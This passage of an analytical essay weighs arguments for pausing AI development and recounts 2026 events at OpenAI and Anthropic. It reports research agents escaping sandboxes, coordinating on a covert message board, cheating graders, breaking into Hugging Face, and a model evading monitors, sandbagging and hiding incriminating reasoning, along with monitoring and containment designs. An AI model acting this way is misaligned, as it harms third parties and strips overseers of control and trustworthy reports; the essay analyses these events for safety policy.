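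Grace doubted that the situation was an arms race at all, and used a simple game to explain why. Two players each decide whether to build powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit. If only one player builds, the builder takes 10 units from the other. In an ordinary arms race, each player does better by building whatever the other does. Grace then added a risk that building destroys everything, which costs each player 10 units. With a 50% risk, the average results for one player are:

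| | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −1 | −6 |
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |

Each player now does best by copying the other. If both expect restraint, neither has a reason to build.

The result depends on the risk, *p*. A player who builds while the other holds back can expect

−1 − 10*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 9 − 20*p*,

which is better than the zero from holding back only if *p* is below 45%. If the other player builds, building gives −1 − 10*p* and holding back gives −10, so building is better until *p* reaches 90%. Below 45% the players race, above 90% neither wants to build, and in between each wants to match the other.

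Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10%. With these payoffs, that is well inside the range where players race. But Grace made up the payoffs and warned that they greatly understate how bad extinction would be. If the payoff for destruction is −100 instead of −10, building alone is worth 9 − 110*p*, and the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%. Each side would then stop for a wide range of beliefs about the danger, if it could be confident that the other had stopped too. That is a good case for inspections and monitoring of chips, but it doesn't help a country that has good reason to think its rival will carry on.

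Grace lists nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning among the technologies that people have slowed out of concern for safety or ethics. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning, even without a grand agreement between governments. Belrose thought AI would be too useful for countries to hold back, and expected a race like the one for nuclear weapons. Most of Grace's examples suggest that commercial pressure is weaker than people assume, but few of them offered a large military advantage, so they're less reassuring about whether rival governments would hold back.

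Belrose also opposed a pause that every country joined. She feared that enforcing it would require something like a world government, which would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Alexander called this fear silly in *Pause For Thought*, arguing that global treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or because they don't work. He expected ordinary people to withdraw their support once a ban affected their laptops. This addresses the worry about tyranny, but it also suggests that a global pause might not last.

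### A pause with a trigger

A conditional pause, which begins only at a stated level of danger, is a compromise between the two sides. Researchers get stronger models to study before the pause begins, and companies far from the threshold give up nothing.

Karnofsky would have preferred the whole world to pause in 2023, but as a compromise he supported company policies that committed to pausing under stated conditions. People who thought catastrophe was remote could agree to stop if a test showed otherwise, and so could people who thought safety research needed stronger models. He thought agreeing that the world should prepare for a pause was more valuable than settling the exact conditions, which people could revise later. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her, and some readers asked whether this had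 influenced him.

A later pause might also build up a smaller overhang. Alexander describes an argument that rapid research now uses up the easy improvements, leaving computing power as the main limit on progress. Computing power grows slowly and visibly, because someone has to raise the money and build the data centres. Epoch AI gives some reason to expect slower growth in the computing power used for training. Training runs longer than about nine months are probably uneconomic, and on current trends frontier runs will reach that length by around 2027, though developers could respond by using more chips.

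Choosing the threshold that triggers a pause is difficult. In 2023 Karnofsky could not rule out that a model only slightly larger than the existing ones, or an existing one with better post-training, would pose a catastrophic risk. Thieves who stole a model's weights could also make it more dangerous later. Tests have since become harder to interpret, because models can often distinguish them from ordinary use. Setting the threshold well below the point of danger would allow for these uncertainties, but a lower threshold stops development sooner, and a very wide margin would in practice mean pausing now.

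A trigger doesn't solve the problem of rivals either, since Anthropic has dropped its unilateral commitments to stop and OpenAI can adjust its requirements in response to a less careful competitor. Karnofsky thought governments would also need to regulate, and more strictly than companies regulate themselves.

He thought the value of a partial pause depended on how it was imposed. An American law against training runs larger than the largest in 2023 would probably do good, he thought, even with weak enforcement at first and no limits on hardware, because it would show other countries how seriously the United States took the danger. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to cancel it. He had little confidence in either judgement, but they suggest that the comparison claim may be true of some pauses and false of others.

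### Whether release shortens the time left

The comparison so far has assumed that, without a pause, releasing models doesn't affect how fast AI advances. Critics say that releases speed it up. Alexander writes that "the fun chatbots burn timeline", meaning that they use up the years that remain before AI becomes dangerous. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of superintelligence had moved from 2043 to 2031 in about a year. Alexander thought forecasters had overreacted, but if they were right, alignment researchers had eight years left instead of twenty.

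ChatGPT drew the public's attention to AI, and it also clearly changed Google's plans. Google had shown a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not opened it to the general public. In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented the new Bing, and in April it merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. During the same months, Microsoft agreed to invest billions more in OpenAI.

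Spending on chips surged as well. In 2023 the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter was growing roughly sixfold a year, which *Trends in AI* connects with the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* credits OpenAI with launching the boom, but estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so most of the boom was outside its control.

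The best answer to this charge is that much of the acceleration would have happened anyway. Epoch AI finds that training compute began growing fivefold a year in 2020, well before ChatGPT. Google already had the technology, and some other company would probably have released a popular chatbot within a year or two. But the cost of training has grown by about 3.5 times a year, and nobody could have kept paying for that without the customers and investors that ChatGPT attracted. Its release may have done more to sustain the growth than to speed it up.

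Another answer is that careful developers should move fast now to build a lead, then use it to slow down just before dangerous systems appear, when extra time is more useful because researchers have the most relevant models to study. Alexander replied that such leads had not lasted. DeepMind had expected to stay ahead, but OpenAI had caught up. Within months of OpenAI's successes, several other companies had comparable language models and small start-ups had comparable image generators. The plan also requires companies that are racing today to slow down when the stakes and profits are higher. Grace found such arguments for speed plausible but also "plausibly wrong", and knew of no decisive analysis of them.

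If releases do shorten the time left, learning from them has a drawback that the case for iterative deployment usually leaves out. A company could lose less time by studying a model with a limited number of users, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, because a private trial attracts fewer competitors than a product with 100 million users. But it would also attract less attention from governments.

### The dispute over Altman's chips

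In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. GZERO Media's *Sam Altman’s chip ambitions* describes the venture, code-named Tigris, as an attempt to add a major manufacturer to an industry prone to bottlenecks.

The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* that the chief executive's plan to end the scarcity of chips contradicted OpenAI's earlier case for hurrying. A year before, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company had written that reaching artificial general intelligence sooner would probably make later progress slower, "due to less of a compute overhang". If the first such system needs nearly all the computing power available, nobody can quickly build a much larger one. That reason to hurry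 depends on chips being scarce. Another critic, quoted in a forum discussion of Lovely's essay, wrote that nobody can raise hardware investment by orders of magnitude and still cite the danger of an overhang as the reason to push forward.

Lovely did not expect Altman to raise $7 trillion, but calculated that even 1% of that amount would nearly double annual spending on chipmaking equipment. He later added on the forum LessWrong that OpenAI had secured computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025.

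Altman's defenders in that discussion made three replies. First, an overhang consists of idle chips, so if companies use every new chip immediately, AI improves continuously and developers see failures as they scale up. Second, manufacturers now design AI chips for particular kinds of model, so a very different and more dangerous system might not run well on them. Third, the investment would have happened even without Altman.

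The first reply addresses the kind of overhang a pause creates, because chips in use produce experience as well as computing power. It is weaker against OpenAI's own argument, which was about how much computing power would exist when artificial general intelligence arrived. Within days, a company could move chips from serving customers to training or running a stronger system, so the more chips there are by then, the faster the next stage could go. One participant likewise argued that if large numbers of chips are the danger, making fewer of them helps.

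The same participant imagined every human sleeping for twenty years and then carrying on exactly where they had left off. AI would arrive twenty years later but no more suddenly. A delay makes the later jump bigger only if something that contributes to it, such as the supply of chips, keeps growing in the meantime. Anyone who opposes a pause because of the overhang therefore has a reason to want slower growth in chips as well. Altman may have decided since 2023 that overhangs matter less than he thought, or that the benefits of more computing power outweigh them. Either view would also weaken the overhang objection to a pause.

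## What the slowdowns of 2026 showed

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, both times after models had escaped the environments meant to contain them. The first time, AI agents under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. The two pauses are the nearest thing so far to a test of the comparison claim, that a pause would lose the gains from release and bring no equal ones. The test is small and imperfect, but OpenAI published a good deal about what had gone wrong, what it did during the first pause and what it lost through the delay.

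### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May and June, OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not plan to release. Many copies worked at once as agents, each in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Many of these sandboxes were supposed to block both internet access and contact between agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents got both through a shared internal service, which they turned into a message board.

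OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the board and found cases of forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know about the board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted its hacking evaluations. By 8 July the agents had set up another board.

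The agents were taking a very hard test of hacking skill. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that were stuck looked for answers on outside services. Over several days from 10 July, they broke into Hugging Face and took some private data. In an independent investigation with Redwood Research, METR (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

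Most of the agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating. Many carried on because they expected the grading program to also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to join in, and one wrote that the others' actions were "clearly unethical".

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on the 19th, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and announced its part on the 21st. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company later acknowledged dozens more incidents from before that date, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia.

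According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthropic and Meta had also reported models escaping their sandboxes in tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

### Why a release would not have revealed the danger

The model behind most of the attack was for internal research only, so the public could not have found its faults. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers, played a smaller part. But customers use Sol with standing instructions and safety filters, which OpenAI had left off in the tests to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later found that the ordinary ChatGPT set-up could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it, so the fault would have looked very rare in public use.

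The incident gives the discovery claim some support only if "real use" includes internal use and testing as well as use by the public, as it seems to for OpenAI. The company turned the hardest hacking tasks into a new test of whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its job. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the runs. OpenAI reported on 1 September that Astra, its next major model, never tried.

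This is a fair example of a lesson carrying over from one system to the next. But some of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take the risk. Better supervision might also have been enough, since OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's reasoning but had not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

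Halting new releases would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI was not releasing the main model involved. Halting training before May would have prevented that model's part in it. For dangers of this kind, the argument about pausing is therefore mainly about training and has little to do with the public's practice with AI.

### Two pauses and a release

Two concerns overlapped in August, the aftermath of the break-in and the hacking ability of Astra, and press accounts date the slowdown differently. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes OpenAI pausing work that month after assessing Astra, while Kahn puts the two-week pause in late July. Both can be right, because OpenAI restricted different work at different times. Its own posts give this order:

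| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After 19 July | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then restored them one by one |
| Between the incident and 18 August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
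| 18 August | Announced the two-week pause, which was over, and said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical, and said it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs |
| 3 September | Released Astra |
| 25 September | Reported that another model had reached the internet on 20 September, and paused training of its most capable models |
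| 23 October | Described stronger containment and the resumption of frontier training |

Critical is the higher of the two danger levels in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stresses that Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI never gave an earlier release date for Astra, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was. The model came out 27 days after the August warning and about two months after the earliest experiments on Astra-class models the company has described. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow within days. By the next week, businesses could use it in OpenAI's workplace and coding products.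 The company limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more approved defenders later.

This was a staged release of a model that OpenAI considered more dangerous than any earlier model. The company monitored every customer session in which Astra used tools, and warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Iterative deployment had therefore resumed within weeks of the first pause, with more checks before and after release.

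### What OpenAI did with the time

The most expensive change was to monitoring. Under the system OpenAI described on 18 August, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and read the model's reasoning and the full sequence of its actions. For the most serious alerts, the system pages safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it thought riskiest. The new rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools.

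The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. That is a large cost for a company that spends so much on computing, but it is small compared with the harm a worse break-in could do.

OpenAI also separated risky work from the internet and from its other systems, so that a model could not escape through a single successful attack. It began to require an alignment evaluation before models like Astra were used more widely inside the company. In training, it used more graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The agents in July had done the opposite, and OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded some complex cheating while training the main model involved.

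Astra behaved better than Sol in several tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The pause does not account for all of this improvement, which OpenAI also attributes to long-running alignment projects, some of which changed the initial training. Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol. Most of the evidence for this comes from tests in which researchers told it to evade the monitors. In those tests, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra concealed reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, but Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. Astra is therefore not clearly safer than Sol, because it misbehaved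 less often but was better at hiding misbehaviour.

OpenAI wrote that pausing brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Some safety research also stopped because it ran on the same systems, and OpenAI moved that work to the new environments first. Both pauses applied to training and internal research, and existing public products stayed available throughout.

### The second escape

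On 20 September an internal research model was taking a test that involved searching for information, again without permission to use the internet. It found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The new monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

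Kahn concluded that the improvements made after July were insufficient, which is fair, since OpenAI had spent weeks trying to prevent this kind of escape. But detection had improved a great deal. In the earlier case, about seven weeks passed between when forbidden internet access was first seen and the decision to stop the runs. The second escape was also far less harmful, though a single model asking a chatbot for help is a much easier case than hundreds of agents working together.

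OpenAI paused again and would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own defences further to look for others. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the result on 23 October. The company had built offline environments for its research models and used its strongest models to try to break out of them. These models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate.

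Defenders of iterative deployment can point out that the weakness in this episode appeared only when OpenAI ran a capable model again, after its staff had done what they could to secure the systems. Supporters of a pause can reply that OpenAI's own models then found further weaknesses in deliberate tests. Engineers can run such tests with existing models while training is halted, and a halt gives them time to repair what they find before the next model arrives.

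When OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment, they had more to repair than they could finish, at least for a few weeks. Belrose had feared that alignment researchers would have little useful to do in a pause. OpenAI's experience supports the researchers who said in 2023 that they had a backlog, though the 2026 backlog came partly from models that a pause in 2023 would have delayed.

### How much a few weeks can show

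Two weeks is too short for most of the effects people argue about. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, and at that rate a two-week delay would build up an overhang of about 6%, too small to notice. The delay also gave rivals little time to overtake OpenAI and legislatures little time to act. It therefore didn't test the strongest objections to a long pause or the strongest hopes for one.

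The pauses were also partial and voluntary. OpenAI decided which work to stop and when to restart it, and it continued smaller runs while other companies kept training. OpenAI also wrote most of the public record. METR and Redwood Research investigated how the agents had behaved in the attack, not how well OpenAI used the time afterwards.

There was also no comparison group. OpenAI might have built the same monitoring without stopping any runs, either more slowly or after another break-in. But it said it had slowed down to take the time these standards needed, which suggests that its managers did not expect to meet them at full speed.

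The pauses give some evidence about whether a company will stop alone. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* records that Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause unilaterally in February, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while careless ones continued, this "could result in a world that is less safe". Six months later OpenAI stopped some of its work alone, and within weeks it released the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI could evidently bear a short unilateral pause, but it had good reasons of its own to secure its systems, and a longer stop would have set it back much more.

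### The new case for slowing down

A week after OpenAI announced its part in the attack, employees of the leading companies published their letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. The letter is compatible with releasing one system after another, but it does not assume that people will have enough time between systems to learn from each, since automated research could shorten that interval sharply. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that OpenAI's description of its pause, "pacing model development", echoed the letter.

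OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), went further on 6 September, writing in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared safety standards. He also thought reading a model's written reasoning, one of OpenAI's main tools, was becoming less reliable.

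His strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was "the need to build defensive systems against the dangers posed by other AI". He argued that only powerful, aligned models could secure infrastructure, protect it from rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection. This differs from the older argument for iterative deployment because the next model is meant mainly to stop other models, and what society learns by using it is secondary.

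The defence argument is strong against one company or country stopping alone, because attackers elsewhere would keep getting better models. It is weaker against a halt that everyone joins. Attackers would still have existing models but would get no stronger ones, and defenders could use the time to repair known flaws. Pachocki seems to accept much of this, since he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority and warned that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

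He kept one part of the older case, writing that progress on alignment had been closely tied to progress in AI generally. His examples were training models on human feedback and monitoring their reasoning, which became possible only with models that reason in writing. Both show stronger systems leading to better safety methods, but the second also shows that further progress can make a method less effective.

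Lehane turned some of this into policy three days later. He wrote that developers should meet a safety standard even if doing so slowed the growth of capabilities. He also said that OpenAI should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people, until it could do so safely. This policy requires some evidence about safety before development can continue, whereas under iterative deployment as OpenAI described it in 2023, much of that evidence came after release.

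### Altman's limits

Altman also voiced support for pacing AI development in mid-September. *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wrote that pacing did not mean stopping, and that OpenAI would not wait for Congress before slowing down. He expected the shift towards safety to have downsides, but thought they were worth accepting to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

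Altman named two ways AI could go very badly, as Kanchwala describes in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. People could lose control of powerful systems, or a few organisations could end up holding most of the power that AI brings. The second danger gives OpenAI a reason to keep releasing models widely even if the public learns little about safety from using them. Altman therefore still supports wide release, but partly for a new reason.

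On 30 November, four years after ChatGPT's launch, he and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as people gained confidence in safety measures and as human abilities grew. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

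The proposal still advances in steps but no longer presumes that the next step may go ahead. It is also consistent with Altman's 2023 objection to a "calendar-clock pause", because its limits depend on evidence rather than dates. But Downes (2026), who writes about learning technology, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in a commentary of the same name. His objection is good if the companies judge how confident to be, because a limit that rises with a developer's confidence won't restrain a confident developer. It is weaker if outsiders judge, and Altman had endorsed independent auditors in September.

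### Anthropic's delay

When OpenAI announced its first pause in August, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than a month later, Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models. He argued that risk prevention needed time to keep up and that progress would still seem fast.

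Amodei still thought the 2023 letter had come too early. The models of that time could not act as coherent agents or carry out cyberattacks, and he compared studying their alignment risks to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Ball reports that Amodei changed his mind because AI had begun to help build its successors across the industry and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group could do.

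The comparison with bacteria is a good argument for pausing later, when there are better models to study, but it weakens the continuity claim. If researchers could learn so little from GPT-4 about the alignment of later systems, then several years of releasing models like it were poor practice for the dangers of 2026, though they may still have been good practice for other things, such as handling misuse or writing laws.

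On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said that no particular incident had prompted the decision (Landymore 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei suggested that legislation require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next.

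The delay is a small halt to training, planned in advance. Unlike OpenAI's first pause, it came before a failure. It also partly resembles iterative deployment, since staff see how a model behaves before it influences its successors. But the delay applies inside the company, whether or not the public has used the model.

Amodei still rejected a general pause because authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. He did not cite society's need to learn from each release. By late 2026, the leaders of both companies justified continuing mainly by citing rivals, defence and benefits. Someone could accept or reject those arguments without any view on iterative deployment.

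### Too much control, or too little

Some critics think AI companies ask for regulation out of self-interest. Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for AI rules had led people to accuse it of regulatory capture, which here means using regulation to protect established companies from competitors.

The suspicion is reasonable, because large developers already employ the lawyers and safety staff that such rules require, and limiting the pace of development tends to keep the leaders ahead. The proposals offer some protection against this, since Lehane wanted the rules to apply only to a handful of well-funded laboratories and to exempt start-ups. But a young company that was about to catch up would still come under the rules just when they would hurt it most. The attack on Hugging Face was real, however, and a rule that benefits the leading companies can still prevent accidents.

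Other critics think the plans are too weak. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job properly. The events at OpenAI partly support Amodei, because staff dismissed an alarm and left monitors off, and more careful staff could have done better. They also support Mowshowitz, because training had made the agents more inclined to cheat, and staff would not have known how to train that out just by being more careful.

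In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls for companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. A pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and the two could then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, American developers should resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. A country that pauses first risks losing part of its lead while it negotiates.

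Their main disagreement is about how long alignment will take. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small. Lifland expects that reducing them that far would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China would allow, and he does not think researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. A six-week delay is a useful part of a workable plan if Amodei is right, but it makes almost no difference if Lifland is.
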